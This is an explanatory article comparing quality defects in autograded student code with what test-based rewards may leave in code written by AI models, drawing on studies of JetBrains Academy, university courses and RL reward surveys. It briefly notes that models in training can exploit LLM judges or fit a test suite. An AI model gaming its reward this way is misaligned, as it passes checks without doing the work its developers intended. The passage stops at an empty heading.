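# Do unit-test rewards leave quality defects in code? Evidence from student autograding and from the training of coding models

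## Background: tests as grades and tests as training rewards

Many programming courses grade student code automatically by running each program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. Companies train AI models to write code in much the same way. The model writes a program, and the test results make the model more or less likely to write similar programs again. Neither kind of test checks whether the code is easy for a person to read or change. Do these grades and rewards leave flaws in the code that the scores don't reflect, and do the findings on students predict what happens to models?

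### What a test checks

A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. Suppose an assignment asks for a function that returns the price of a museum ticket: 20 euros for adults, 10 for anyone under 18, and 5 euros off for members. Five tests might look like this, each giving an age, a yes-or-no value for membership, and the price that should come back:

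```python
assert ticket_price(30, False) == 20
assert ticket_price(30, True) == 15
assert ticket_price(17, False) == 10
assert ticket_price(17, True) == 5
assert ticket_price(18, False) == 20
```

This function passes all five:

```python
ADULT_AGE = 18
ADULT_PRICE = 20
CHILD_PRICE = 10
MEMBER_DISCOUNT = 5

def ticket_price(age, is_member):
    """Return the price of one ticket in euros."""
    price = ADULT_PRICE if age >= ADULT_AGE else CHILD_PRICE
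    if is_member:
        price -= MEMBER_DISCOUNT
    return price
```

So does this one:

```python
def ticket_price(a, b):
    x = 0
    temp = a
    if b == True:
        if a >= 18:
            x = 20
            x = x - 5
            return x
        else:
            x = 10
            x = x - 5
            return x
    else:
        if a >= 18:
            x = 20
            return x
        else:
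            x = 10
            return x
```

The messy version has at least these defects:

- The names `a`, `b` and `x` tell a reader nothing.
- Nothing uses the variable `temp`, and every branch overwrites the starting value of `x`.
- Comparing `b` with `True` is redundant, since `b` is already true or false.
- The numbers 18, 20, 10 and 5 appear without explanation, and each appears twice.
- The age check and the discount both occur in two places, inside nested conditions.
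- No comment or description explains what the function does.

Each of these is a quality defect, meaning a flaw in style, structure or clarity that does not make the code fail its tests. These defects cause problems later, when someone changes the code. If the museum changes the member discount, the clean version needs one edit and the messy version needs two. A programmer who misses one of the two will give adults and children different discounts.

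The two functions are equal in functional correctness, which is whether code produces the required behaviour, as measured by tests. They differ in maintainability, which is how easily people can read, change and extend code without breaking it. ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software quality, treats these as separate characteristics. Kadam (2026) builds on that standard in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of ways to improve model-written code. Kadam measures correctness with tests and judges maintainability by naming, structure, complexity, idiomatic style and documentation, with separate measures for speed and security.

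Teachers have more specific terms for code quality. *A Systematic Mapping Study of Code Quality in Education* (Keuning et al., 2023) uses eight headings from an existing rubric for student code: documentation, layout, naming, flow, expressions, idiom, decomposition and modularisation. The messy ticket function does badly on at least four (documentation, naming, flow and expressions). Programmers also speak of "code smells", which are signs of a design problem in working code, such as duplication or unused code. Refactoring means improving code in steps without changing its behaviour.

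Tools can check some of this automatically. A static analyser inspects code without running it and reports suspected defects; a linter, such as pylint for Python, is one kind. A linter can easily find the unused variable, the comparison with `True` and the missing description. Poor names are harder to detect, because no general rule connects `a` with an age. Other tools compute metrics. One of the best known, McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a function. It is 3 for the clean version and 4 for the messy one, a small difference given how much harder the messy one is to work with. In any study that measures quality with an analyser, the number of reports is likewise only a proxy for maintainability.

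Passing tests is itself a proxy for correctness. Five tests check five inputs, and a different five might miss different mistakes. In an experiment by Clegg and colleagues, grades for the same programs varied significantly with the test suite used.

### Tests as grades

An autograder is a system that grades student programs automatically, usually by running a set of tests. *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea back to the 1960s and attributes its current popularity largely to growing classes. A test suite applies the same checks to every student's program in seconds, while several human graders would take days and differ in how they grade.

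The commercial platform Gradescope is a typical modern example. The instructor uploads a setup script and a grading script. According to Gradescope's *Technical Details*, when a student submits, the platform starts a fresh container (an isolated, disposable software environment), copies the student's code into it, runs the grading script and collects a file of results. The student sees the results as soon as the run ends and can resubmit without limit. The autograder score comes from the most recent submission, according to Gradescope's *Grading a Programming Assignment*. The University at Buffalo's *Create an Autograder*, a guide for instructors using the Autolab platform, describes nearly the same sequence.

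This cycle gives students a clear stopping point. Once every test passes, tidying the code doesn't raise the test score, and a mistake could lower it until the next submission.

Some instructors award points for each test passed, so a half-working program earns partial credit. Instructors also differ in whether they show students all, some or none of the tests before the deadline. Messer and colleagues explain that instructors hide tests mainly to stop students from writing code that simply returns the expected answers. Because tests need fixed names to call, the assignment usually dictates the names of functions and classes, and often supplies starter code. This pushes instructors towards short, closed tasks, so students get little practice in naming things or designing larger programs. The defects in autograded code are also likely to be mostly small and local, because the students made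 few large design decisions.

Human graders often look at more than test results. The grading rubric in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024) has separate headings for correctness, code elegance, documentation and readability, and an A requires most of the code to be easy to maintain and extend. In Gradescope, instructors can optionally add a manual rubric of this sort to the automatic score.

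Messer and colleagues reviewed 121 papers from 2017 to 2021 on automatic grading and feedback tools and recorded which skills each tool assessed. Their data indicate how common it is for these tools to assess anything beyond correctness.

| What the tool assesses | Papers |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 66% |
| Correctness and readability | 15% |
| Correctness, readability and maintainability | 6% |
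| Correctness and maintainability | 4% |
| Readability and maintainability | 3% |
| Readability only | 4 papers |
| Maintainability only | 1 paper |
| Documentation only | none |

In total, at least nine papers in ten assess correctness, roughly a quarter assess readability in some form, and about one in seven assesses maintainability. The reviewers define "maintainability" more narrowly than the standard does, using it for problems such as duplication and needless complexity, and count readability and documentation separately. These figures slightly overstate how much the tools assess beyond correctness. The only paper on maintainability alone is about a system that teaches students to write better tests, and one tool that grades both correctness and documentation checks whether comments exist, not how good they are.

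The table counts research papers, not courses, and a course that uses a correctness-only tool may still have a teaching assistant read the code. The emphasis on correctness does not seem to have shifted much since. *Exploring the Role of Automated Feedback in Programming Education* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies published up to September 2024 and also found that most systems concentrate on detecting errors and checking correctness.

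### Tests as training rewards

A language model writes code piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities that depend on the model's parameters, the numbers inside it. Reinforcement learning adjusts those parameters using scores for the model's output. In each round of training on code, roughly, the model writes several solutions to a programming problem, and tests run each solution and give it a score, called the reward. The training procedure then changes the parameters slightly to make higher-scoring solutions more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The next round starts from the updated model.

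In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had their models write 16 solutions to each of 64 problems at each of 768 training steps. That makes close to 800,000 programs in a fairly small academic run. Nobody is going to read them all, so developers like tests for much the same reason that instructors of large courses do.

Li and colleagues tested whether the training equivalent of partial credit helps. The usual reward is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise, so when every attempt at a hard problem fails, the model gets no signal about which attempt was better. Rewarding the share of tests passed can distinguish between failed attempts, but it did not reliably improve the final models. Qwen3-4B, for example, solved 46.4% of unseen problems per attempt after all-or-nothing training and 44.2% after training on the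 share of tests passed. Li and colleagues explain this partly by noting that a program can pass many tests through brute force or by fitting the particular test suite, while a program one small fix away from correct may pass few.

To train models on whole software projects, developers often take tests from past changes to real projects. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper from the group that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, describes this process. Developers choose a change that fixed a reported problem on the code-sharing site GitHub, restore the project to its state before the fix, and keep the tests that accompanied the change. These tests must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The model then attempts its own repair, and its reward depends on whether the tests pass.

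A test-only reward depends only on test results. A quality reward is a part of the training reward that scores style, structure or maintainability. If both ticket functions were among a model's sixteen solutions, a test-only reward would give them the same score.

CodeRL, an early landmark from 2022, combined feedback from unit tests with a critic, a second model that learns to predict how well a program will do. Later reasoning models, especially DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, brought much wider attention to training on automatically checkable results. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

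Tests are still the usual source of reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that rewards from compiling and running code remain dominant, although rewards based on learned preferences are growing fastest. It advises developers to base the reward on tests wherever tests take little compute to run and, where possible, to count other signals only once the code works. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), which trains models to score code on several criteria, also calls test execution the dominant approach. It adds that this stage of training "has largely avoided improving code quality along non-functional axes", partly because optimising for several goals at once is difficult. *CodeMidas* (2026), a recent example of test-based training, uses rewards from automatically generated tests and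 no learned judge.

The Qwen Team describes the trade-off from a developer's perspective. Unit tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool, but they "cover only a thin layer of intent". Language models that act as judges can assess more of what the user wanted, though a model in training may learn to exploit them. Expert human reviewers can assess intent and are hard to fool, but their work cannot scale. Commercial developers disclose only part of their training recipes, so the surveys are better evidence about published research than about the leading products.

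### Three possible effects on defects

A reward can leave quality defects as they are, add to them, or remove them.

The natural starting assumption is that a test-only reward leaves quality defects in code. If clean and messy solutions pass equally often, the reward doesn't favour either, so the model should go on producing defects about as often as it did before training.

The reward could add defects if some untidy habit raised the chance of passing the tests, such as writing more special cases and precautionary checks than the code needs. The training method might also contribute. Kadam cites two findings about length. Singhal and colleagues found that when models train on human preferences, much of the improvement in reward comes from longer answers. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method that compares several answers to one task, has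 a bias that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. Both effects could plausibly make code wordier, but as Kadam notes, neither group studied code quality directly.

Test rewards would remove quality defects only if tidy code passed more often than messy code. This is conceivable on long tasks, where a model has to build on its earlier code and could make mistakes if that code is messy. Developers would hope for the same effect from a quality reward.

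To tell these effects apart, researchers need to compare the same model before and after training, or two copies trained with different rewards. Counting defects in code that passed its tests shows only that the tests did not detect them. The model may have learned to produce them earlier, from human-written code, just as a student may write a clumsy function because nobody has yet taught them a better way.

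## Two million passing submissions on JetBrains Academy

JetBrains Academy is an online platform where people learn programming through small tasks that build up to a finished project. *Analyzing the Quality of Submissions in Online Programming Courses* (Tigina, Keuning and colleagues, 2023) examined more than two million Java and Python programs that had passed every test there. About nine in ten of the students' first passing attempts had none of the defects the study counted. That would be a low defect rate for code that only had to pass tests, but the platform also graded these students on code quality.

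### Tests first, then a quality grade

The platform first runs tests on each submission, as an ordinary autograder does. If every test passes, it runs Hyperstyle, a static analyser for student code, which reports quality issues and grades the code's quality. The editor highlights the lines with issues. The student can then move on to the next task, or revise the code and resubmit it for a better grade. The quality grade does not directly affect the course result, so students who ignore it can still finish the course.

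Birillo, Vlasov and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperstyle*, explain how they built the tool. They took checks from professional linters and dropped those that make little sense for short exercises, such as checks for performance problems in heavily loaded systems. This left 600 checks for Python and 222 for Java, in five categories:

- **Code style:** the code departs from the language's usual style guide.
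- **Code complexity:** the solution is badly designed or needlessly complicated.
- **Error-proneness:** the code contains a potential bug, even though it passes the tests.
- **Best practices:** the code uses the language in an inefficient or outdated way.
- **Minor issues:** mostly spelling and similar problems, which don't lower the grade.

Hyperstyle grades the code separately on many narrow points, such as line length, and uses the lowest grade as the overall grade. A student can't make up for overly complex conditions with neat spacing. The tool can also lower the grade if a student repeats the same errors across recent solutions. Hyperskill, the site that hosts the tasks, shows learners four levels (Awesome, Good, Okay and Needs improvement) and advises them to keep working until they reach at least Good.

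Three experienced programmers set the thresholds for each grade and tested them on large samples of student code. They then revised the thresholds, partly because a test group of students had reported unreasonably low grades. Code with the top grade has no common quality errors but may still have less common ones.

### What the researchers counted

The platform gave Tigina and colleagues a year of passing submissions, from September 2020 to September 2021. After filtering, the dataset looked like this:

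| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 415 | 364 |
| Students | 37,892 | 46,863 |
| Passing submissions | 1,073,018 | 1,345,332 |
| First attempts with at least one issue | 8% | 11% |

A "first attempt" here is a student's first *passing* solution to a task. The researchers chose these because the student had not yet seen the analyser's feedback on that solution. First attempts made up 78% of the Java submissions and 86% of the Python ones, so the bottom row amounts to roughly 67,000 Java and 127,000 Python programs with issues.

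The percentages exclude any series of more than five passing solutions by one student to the same task, which made up about 5% of the data. The researchers also tried to exclude issues that came from a task's template, the code its creator had already written for students to complete.

Leaving out formatting issues, such as wrong indentation and missing spaces, probably matters most. Tigina and colleagues did so because these issues are well studied and easy to correct, but they are also more common than the others. In a small test in the Hyperstyle paper, Birillo and colleagues asked 17 people, from beginners to professional Java programmers, to solve six short tasks. About half of the 107 solutions had formatting issues, 201 in total. If Tigina and colleagues had counted formatting, their rates would have been much higher than 8% and 11%.

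### The commonest issues

| Rank | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Variable that nothing uses | Text joined piece by piece with `+` |
| 2 | Imported library that nothing uses | Hand-typed constant that the `math` library already provides |
| 3 | Possible missing `break` in a `switch`, so that one case runs on into the next | Multi-line text passed directly to a function |
| 4 | Condition with too many parts | Overly complex `elif` branches |
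| 5 | Loop that counts positions when it could go through the items directly | Loop variable that nothing uses |

Unused variables, the top Java issue, were especially common in one task. It asked students to read several values and put them into a text, but the text didn't need all the values. A simplified solution might look like this:

```java
String name = scanner.next();
String city = scanner.next();
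int age = scanner.nextInt();
System.out.println(name + " is " + age + " years old.");
```

The program has to read the city to get to the age, but it never uses the variable `city` afterwards. A reader may wonder whether the programmer forgot something. A few students avoided this by calling `scanner.next()` without storing the result, but 80% of submissions to the task had an unused variable.

The fifth Python issue often appeared in a task that asked for the average of some numbers:

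```python
n = int(input())
total = 0
for i in range(n):
    total += int(input())
print(total / n)
```

The loop needs to run `n` times, but the program never uses the value of `i`. By convention, Python programmers write `for _ in range(n)` to tell readers that the value doesn't matter. In this task, 48% of submissions had the issue on the first attempt.

The issues in the table differ widely in how much harm they do. Replacing `i` with an underscore makes the loop slightly clearer at best. A missing `break` can produce a wrong result for an input that the tests don't cover. Another Java issue in the study is comparing text with `input.equals("0")`, which makes the program crash if `input` is null (Java's term for having no value). Writing `"0".equals(input)` instead avoids the crash.

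The top Python issue, joining strings with `+`, is partly a matter of taste. wemake-python-styleguide, a set of checks for Python code, has a rule against it and recommends `.format` instead, but many programmers would accept `"Hello, " + name`. The 11% for Python and the 8% for Java come from different sets of checks and different tasks, so they don't show that Python students write worse code.

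### Defects that came from the tasks

When an issue was unusually common, Tigina and colleagues looked at which tasks it came from and read about 20 submissions with the issue and 20 without. In many cases, the task had led students to write code with that issue.

One Python task asked students to print several lines of text. On the first attempt, 88% passed the multi-line text directly to the `print` function, which Hyperstyle reports as an issue. The task's lesson had taught them to do this. Another task asked beginners to print the product of 1, 2 and 3. The obvious answer, `print(1 * 2 * 3)`, triggers a warning about a meaningless calculation, because the programmer could write 6 instead. This task produced about 85% of all warnings of that type.

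In one Java task, students were supposed to try to find a maximum without a loop, and the template imported a library for that purpose. Some students wrote a loop anyway and got a warning about the unused import. More advanced students solved the task with a different library and got the same warning.

Some templates already contained defects. Birillo, Artser and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Code Quality Issues in Pre-written Templates of Programming Tasks*, looked for these in the same 415 Java tasks. Running an analyser on the template alone doesn't work well, because a template is incomplete. It may not compile, or it may define a variable that looks unused until the student adds code that uses it.

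They instead looked for issues that students left in place. If more than half of the students who solved a task had the same issue in all their passing solutions, the algorithm attributed it to the template. They found 172 template issues this way, in 61 of the 415 tasks (14.7%). The most common, with 68 cases, was the "magic number", a number that appears in the code without a name or explanation. In one template the magic numbers were inside a comment, so the analyser reported them only after students had followed the instructions and turned the comment into working code.

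Many students complained in comments on the platform that their grades had dropped because of code they hadn't written. The developers have since fixed 51 issues in 27 tasks.

Tigina and colleagues used this algorithm to remove template issues from their own counts, but it makes mistakes. In a manual check of 85 Java tasks, 63 of the 78 issues it attributed to templates came from them, and it missed another 23 template issues. The main study's counts therefore probably still include some defects written by the task creators, and the algorithm wrongly removed some written by students.

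### What students did after passing

Students usually submitted one passing solution to a task and stopped. Among series of consecutive passing solutions by one student to one task, 81% in Java and 87% in Python contained a single solution. Over 90% of these single solutions had no issue apart from formatting, so the figures don't show that students ignored quality. The students who submitted the rest saw at least one non-formatting issue and didn't fix it.

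For students who resubmitted, the researchers compared the first and last solutions. If 1,000 first solutions had an issue and 200 last solutions had it, they counted the issue as remaining in 20% of cases. This measure leaves out everyone who stopped after one solution, so it overstates how willing students were overall to fix issues.

Students usually fixed issues that were easy to understand and needed only a small edit. In Java, unused imports and stray semicolons remained in fewer than 15% of cases. In Python, the same was true of unused loop variables and of variables named after a built-in function, such as `max`. Lessons seem to have helped. One lesson explained that Python programmers can write `a < b < c` instead of `a < b and b < c`, and 83% of students fixed that issue by their last solution.

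Other issues usually remained. In Java, a missing call to the parent class's constructor and the pointless addition of an empty string to another string each remained in more than 90% of cases. Most of the common Python issues remained in more than half of cases.

A few issues became *more* common between the first and last solutions. In Java, the number of solutions with an assignment inside a condition rose by 14%. Students often began with something like this:

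```java
int x = scanner.nextInt();
while (x != 0) {
    total += x;
    x = scanner.nextInt();
}
```

They then shortened it:

```java
int x;
while ((x = scanner.nextInt()) != 0) {
    total += x;
}
```

The condition now reads a number, stores it and compares it with zero. PMD, one of the linters that Hyperstyle uses for Java, warns that assignments like this make code more complicated and harder to read. It has a setting, off by default, that permits them in `while` loops. The shorter version removes a repeated line, so some programmers would prefer it.

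Tigina and colleagues suspect that many students copied this construction. Students can look at other people's public solutions once they pass a task, and many of the shortened versions arrived within five minutes of the first, which is consistent with copying but doesn't prove it.

Python students made a similar change with formatted strings, which let a programmer insert values into text. Almost all the students with this issue had started with clean code and then moved calculations into the string to save a line, as in `f'Amount={int(round(tax_amount))}!'`. The researchers attributed this to inexperience with refactoring.

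### Dozens of attempts for a better grade

Some students resubmitted many times to improve code that already passed. The researchers examined these long series separately, this time including formatting issues. Removing automated accounts left 5,180 Java series and 2,786 Python series. More than nine in ten had between 6 and 10 passing solutions, but a few had 30 or more.

One Java student submitted 39 passing solutions to a task about printing lines in reverse order. The first had 19 issues, almost all of them about spacing in `for` loops. The student quickly fixed several, then made 35 attempts to find the last missing spaces. The editor highlighted the line but not the position within it, so the student seems to have tried one combination after another. The student later replaced one of the loops with a simpler kind and finished with the highest grade. The final code still had a few issues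 that didn't affect the grade.

A Python student made 47 attempts at a program that calculates how many desks a school needs. The first version had 17 issues, again mostly about spacing. While fixing them, the student added unnecessary brackets around a condition, which created new issues that took 27 attempts to remove. The final program was shorter and much cleaner than the first, but it too had issues that didn't count towards the grade.

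Tigina and colleagues conclude that the grade is a good incentive, even though it doesn't directly affect the course result. Their two case studies support this, since both students kept working until the grade was high and left the ungraded issues alone. But they spent most of their effort on spaces and brackets, which do little for maintainability. Both cases are also extreme, so they can't show how strongly the grade influenced the typical student, who submitted once.

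### Would the code have been worse without the grade?

The rates of 8% and 11% come from students who knew the platform would check quality. Even on a first attempt, most had probably seen Hyperstyle's feedback on earlier tasks and could have learned from it. The rates therefore don't measure how many defects students produce when their code is checked only by tests.

Birillo and colleagues made a more direct comparison in the Hyperstyle paper. Before they introduced Hyperstyle, JetBrains Academy and a related platform, Stepik, told students only how many tests they had passed. The researchers ran Hyperstyle on publicly available student submissions from before and after the change and calculated each student's median number of issues per submission.

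| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Python students in the sample | 150 | 150 |
| Python submissions | 9,843 | 14,407 |
| Java students in the sample | 145 | 149 |
| Java submissions | 2,000 | 3,192 |
| Java students with a median above eight issues | 56 | 1 |

After the change, the number of Python students with a median of zero issues quadrupled. The share of Java students with a median above eight issues fell from well over a third to almost none.

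The differences are large, but Birillo and colleagues call them only "circumstantial evidence" that the tool helped. They compared different students from different periods, and the tasks or the mix of students may also have changed. The later sample could include resubmissions that students had cleaned up after reading the feedback, so the figures don't show how much first attempts improved. The differences also can't be attributed to the grade alone, because students received explanations of each issue with it.

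A randomised trial in an ungraded course gives some idea of how students respond to feedback alone. Woodrow, Malik and Piech (2024), in *AI Teaches the Art of Elegant Coding*, offered style feedback to students in Code in Place, a free online programming course with over 8,000 students. The feedback combined simple automatic checks with comments from GPT-3.5, a language model that could point out problems linters usually miss, such as a variable called `weight_str` (short for "weight string") that held a number. Students could request the feedback only after their code had passed every test.

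Of the 3,265 students who could request feedback immediately but received no reminder, 6.56% used it. Of another 4,195 students, whom the course prompted to view the feedback once their tests passed, 44.69% did. Students were randomly assigned to these groups, so the prompt probably caused the difference. Students who viewed the feedback were also more likely to edit their working code and received higher style scores, but they chose to view it, so they may already have cared more about style.

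Without a prompt, very few students looked for ways to improve code that already worked. JetBrains Academy showed its feedback automatically and attached a grade to it, and the trial can't separate the effects of those two features. But the trial suggests that students who saw only test results would be unlikely to tidy their code as often as students on JetBrains Academy did. Studies of university courses give a better picture of the defects such students leave in their code.

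## Defects in correct programs from university courses

The University of Campinas in Brazil teaches introductory Python to about 600 students a semester. An autograder grades their assignments based only on how many tests the code passes. For *When Test Cases Are Not Enough* (2023), Silva, Caceffo and Azevedo collected 2,959 final submissions to six early assignments from this course. Of these, 2,874 had passed every test, and the researchers read 2,441 of those by hand.

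### Courses that check only correctness

Silva and colleagues were looking for signs that a student had misunderstood something even though the program worked. One of their examples is much like this:

```python
balance = int(input())
if balance >= 0:
    print("in credit")
elif balance < 0:
    print("overdrawn")
else:
    balance = balance
```

A balance that isn't zero or more must be negative, so the `elif` condition is always true when the program reaches it, and the `else` branch can never run. A plain `else: print("overdrawn")` could replace both. Silva and colleagues think the student added the `else` out of a belief that every `if` needs one.

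The researchers identified 45 such misconceptions. Some students wrote loops that run only once. Some named a function `max`, which hides Python's built-in `max`. Others compared the input with the test cases they could see and printed the expected answers.

Silva and colleagues wrote detectors for 14 of the worst misconceptions and ran them on 11,141 correct submissions from 2020 and 2022. Uninformative names appeared in 36.7% of submissions, a missing `else` or `elif` in 26.8%, and rechecking a condition, as in the example above, in 2.4%. Nine of the 14 misconceptions each appeared in less than 2%.

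The two highest figures come from crude rules. The detector for names checks only length, and flags a program if more than 70% of its names are too short. The minimum is four characters for variables and eight for functions, so `age` and `add_tax` both count as too short. The other detector flags an `if` and `elif` without a final `else`, although omitting the `else` is sometimes correct.

Effenberger and Pelánek (2022), in *Code Quality Defects Across Introductory Programming Topics*, used stricter detectors on a larger set of programs. They analysed 114,000 correct Python solutions by 11,000 students to 161 problems, each solvable in 2 to 20 lines. The solutions came from a Czech learning site for high-school and university students, which also gives feedback only on correctness. They first ran general linters and other broad checks to see what kinds of defects existed, then wrote detectors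 for 32 of them, designed to raise no false alarms.

One problem asks for a function that decides whether to fine someone under 18 for drinking beer. Many students write something like this:

```python
def gets_fine(age, has_beer):
    if age < 18 and has_beer == True:
        return True
    else:
        return False
```

The whole function body could be `return age < 18 and has_beer`. More than nine in ten students solve the problem, but 90% of the correct solutions have at least one defect. In 58%, the student wrapped the answer in an unnecessary `if` and `else`, and in 56%, unnecessarily compared something with `True`.

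This problem is an extreme case. On average across the site's 17 problem sets, 52.7% of correct solutions had a defect, and 31.5% did when formatting defects were excluded. Code that a small local edit could simplify appeared in 15.1% of solutions, duplicate code in 13.3%, poor names in 6.2% and unused code in 1.6%.

### Larger collections of Java programs

*Code Quality Issues in Student Programs* (Keuning, Heeren and Jeuring, 2017) uses four weeks of data from the 2014–15 academic year in the Blackbox database, which records the work of consenting users of BlueJ, a Java editor for beginners. The data contain 453,526 files and about 2.66 million snapshots, which are versions of a file that BlueJ recorded as the student worked.

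All of this code compiled, but much of it was unfinished, and the researchers didn't know what task each student was trying to solve. The data therefore can't show how many defects remain in correct programs. They better show what students do about defects while they work.

Keuning and colleagues counted how often 24 issues detectable by the linter PMD appeared. The issues concerned structure and algorithms, not formatting, names or comments. They later dropped one issue because many of its warnings looked like false alarms. The most common of the rest, found in 8.2% of files, was a variable that belongs to a whole class but is used by only one method. Overly complex methods appeared in 7.7% of files and duplicated code in 4.7%. The needless `if` around a true-or-false answer, which was common in the beer problem, appeared in only 1.9%.

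Another large Java collection comes from Web-CAT, an open-source autograder developed at Virginia Tech. Edwards, Kandru and Rajagopal (2017) analysed over 500,000 submissions from four courses there. *Common Code Quality Issues of Novice Java Programmers* (Kohlbacher, Vierhauser and Groher, 2023) reports that the data covered more than 3,000 students over five semesters, and that two linters, Checkstyle and PMD, found nearly ten million issues, or just under 20 per submission. These students could resubmit, and many submissions were not correct programs.

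Most of the issues were formatting problems and missing documentation. *Are a Static Analysis Tool Study's Findings Static?* (Liu, Calver and Craig, 2024) repeated the study with 1,270 Python students and again found mostly formatting issues, even though instructors had told the students to use their editor's automatic formatter. The next most common category was "coding flaws", meaning code likely to contain a mistake.

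Kohlbacher and colleagues also analyzed two years of homework from 284 students in an introductory Java course. Tutors graded the homework by hand and commented on its quality, but the course didn't strictly enforce its style guidelines, for example by deducting points.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Code | Only code that passed tests? | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
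| Silva and colleagues | 11,141 Python submissions | Yes | 14 misconceptions | 36.7% of submissions for the commonest, under 2% for nine others |
| Effenberger and Pelánek | 114,000 Python solutions | Yes | 32 defects | 52.7% of solutions, or 31.5% without formatting |
| Edwards and colleagues | Over 500,000 Java submissions | No | Checkstyle and PMD issues, including formatting and documentation | Just under 20 issues per submission |
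| Keuning and colleagues | 453,526 Java files | No | 24 structural issues | About 18 issues per 1,000 lines, leaving out the doubtful one |
| Kohlbacher and colleagues | 13,665 Java files | No | 108 rules, including style | About 145 violations per 1,000 lines |

The last two rows both come from PMD, yet one rate is eight times the other. Most of the gap comes from style rules, such as those on short names, brackets and naming conventions, which produced 83.2% of the violations Kohlbacher and colleagues found. Without those rules, their rate falls to about 24 per 1,000 lines, close to the 18 that Keuning and colleagues found. The remaining rules still differ between the studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the two groups of students wrote code of fairly similar structural quality.

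A single rule can greatly change the share of files counted as defective. In a trial run with 170 PMD issues, Keuning and colleagues found one that appeared in 84.2% of files. The rule behind it recommends declaring a method argument `final` if the code never reassigns it. Beginners may never have heard of this keyword, and leaving it out does little harm. If the researchers had kept the rule and counted every file with at least one issue as defective, the share would have been at least 84.2%.

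Longer programs have more room for defects. The easiest problems on the Czech site produced almost none, and the share of defective solutions generally rose with difficulty. The type of task matters too. Some problems ask for a function that works on any input, while others ask students to draw one particular picture, which they can do by copying the same commands several times. Duplicate code appeared in 24.5% of solutions to the drawing problems on loops but in 0.9% of solutions to the ordinary problems on `for` loops.

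A quality grade probably lowers the defect rate as well. On JetBrains Academy, 8% of Java and 11% of Python first attempts had issues, but comparing these figures with those from the studies above exaggerates the grade's effect. The 31.5% from Effenberger and Pelánek gives every problem equal weight within its set, and every set equal weight in the total. The JetBrains Academy figures give every submission equal weight, so tasks with many submissions count for more. Weighting the Czech data by submission lowers the figure *including* formatting from 53% to 31%, because most students solve the easy problems and fewer reach the hard ones. The figure without formatting must be lower still. The two platforms also used different rules and different tasks, so we can't use the remaining difference to measure how much the grade helped.

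### Do defects fade with practice?

Students mostly don't stop writing these defects, at least within one course. On the Czech site, most defects became more common in later problem sets, and many students still compared values with `True` in the last set. Some of this increase is because later programs were longer, so it doesn't mean that students were getting worse. But a student who had learned to avoid a defect should avoid it in a long program too.

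Kohlbacher and colleagues likewise found that violations hardly changed over the course. In the Blackbox data, issues were rare in September, when students had learned little Java, and then stayed at about the same level, except that problems such as overlong methods and duplicated code increased.

At Campinas, defect rates depended on the kind of code each assignment called for. Students write few functions before the recursion topic, so functions that read variables from outside their own scope were almost absent early on, but they appeared in 39.8% of the recursion submissions. Uninformative names fell from 61.8% in the first topic to 19.1% in the topic on lists and text, then rose to 60.7% for recursion. The recursion figures come from only 201 submissions, so they may reflect a particular assignment.

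Students' code improves somewhat over several courses. Edwards and colleagues found that more experienced students had fewer issues, although the most frequent kinds stayed the same. Breuker and colleagues, whose work Keuning and colleagues summarise, compared first- and second-year students on 22 measures of code quality. About half of the measures showed no major difference, but second-year students wrote shorter methods and used fewer very short names. Neither comparison can separate the effects of practice from those of teaching, and weaker students may have dropped out before the later courses.

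Students also leave most structural problems unfixed while working on a program. For 14 of the 23 types of issue that Keuning and colleagues tracked, fewer than one in ten occurrences disappeared in a later snapshot. Students removed almost half of their empty `if` statements, probably because they had not finished writing them, but only 2.2% of the issues with classes that had too many methods. Some of these removals may not have been repairs, since a student may have deleted the code for another reason.

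Repeated testing might even make code more complex. Keuning and colleagues describe a study by Pettit and colleagues of over 45,000 submissions to a system that gave feedback from tests. Measures of length and complexity rose with each attempt, and students whose attempts were limited wrote better code by those measures. Part of the rise must come from students adding parts missing from their first attempt. But it is also consistent with a common habit of adding a special case each time a test fails and never going back to simplify.

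### What targeted feedback changes

Effenberger and Pelánek tried to reduce the needless `if` and `else` without telling students they had done anything wrong. They added three problems whose starter code returned a true-or-false expression directly. The share of solutions with the defect then fell from about 70% to about 40% in the original problems, which they left unchanged. In the new problems, 10–20% of students deleted the starter code and wrote an `if` anyway.

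PyTA is a static analyser for Python that explains its warnings in simpler language than professional tools do. Liu and Petersen (2019) let students choose whether to use it. Silva and colleagues report that those who did had fewer errors per assignment and needed fewer submissions to correct an error. They also needed fewer submissions to pass all the tests, so the difference was not limited to style. However, more careful students may have been more likely to use the tool.

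Albluwi and Salter gave static analysis tools to students in a beginners' Java course and compared first submissions with final ones. According to Kohlbacher and colleagues, the tools found over a million issues in code from 968 students, and only 20.3% of them were in final submissions. This result is far better than in the Blackbox data, probably partly because 60% of the issues concerned formatting and documentation, which students can fix without redesigning anything.

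Installing a code-quality tool may do little by itself to improve students' code. BlueJ users can add Checkstyle, PMD or a tool for design patterns as extensions. Keuning and colleagues found 19.7 issues per 1,000 lines in files from students with one of these extensions, and 18.2 in files from students without one. The students with extensions may have been working on harder programs, and it is unknown how many read the warnings. Keuning and colleagues point out that many of PMD's checks don't suit beginners and could lead them to ignore the tool.

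Kandru (2018), in *Intelligent Goal-Oriented Feedback for Java Programming Assignments*, saw a similar problem in Web-CAT, where students received long lists of uncategorised comments and could easily miss the serious ones. Kandru's redesign sorted the comments into four groups and put style last, after coding mistakes, the student's own tests and the program's behaviour.

Even feedback that works may not create lasting habits. Effenberger and Pelánek cite a tutoring system by Wiese and colleagues that improved students' code while they were using it but not when they worked outside it.

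### Not knowing better and not bothering

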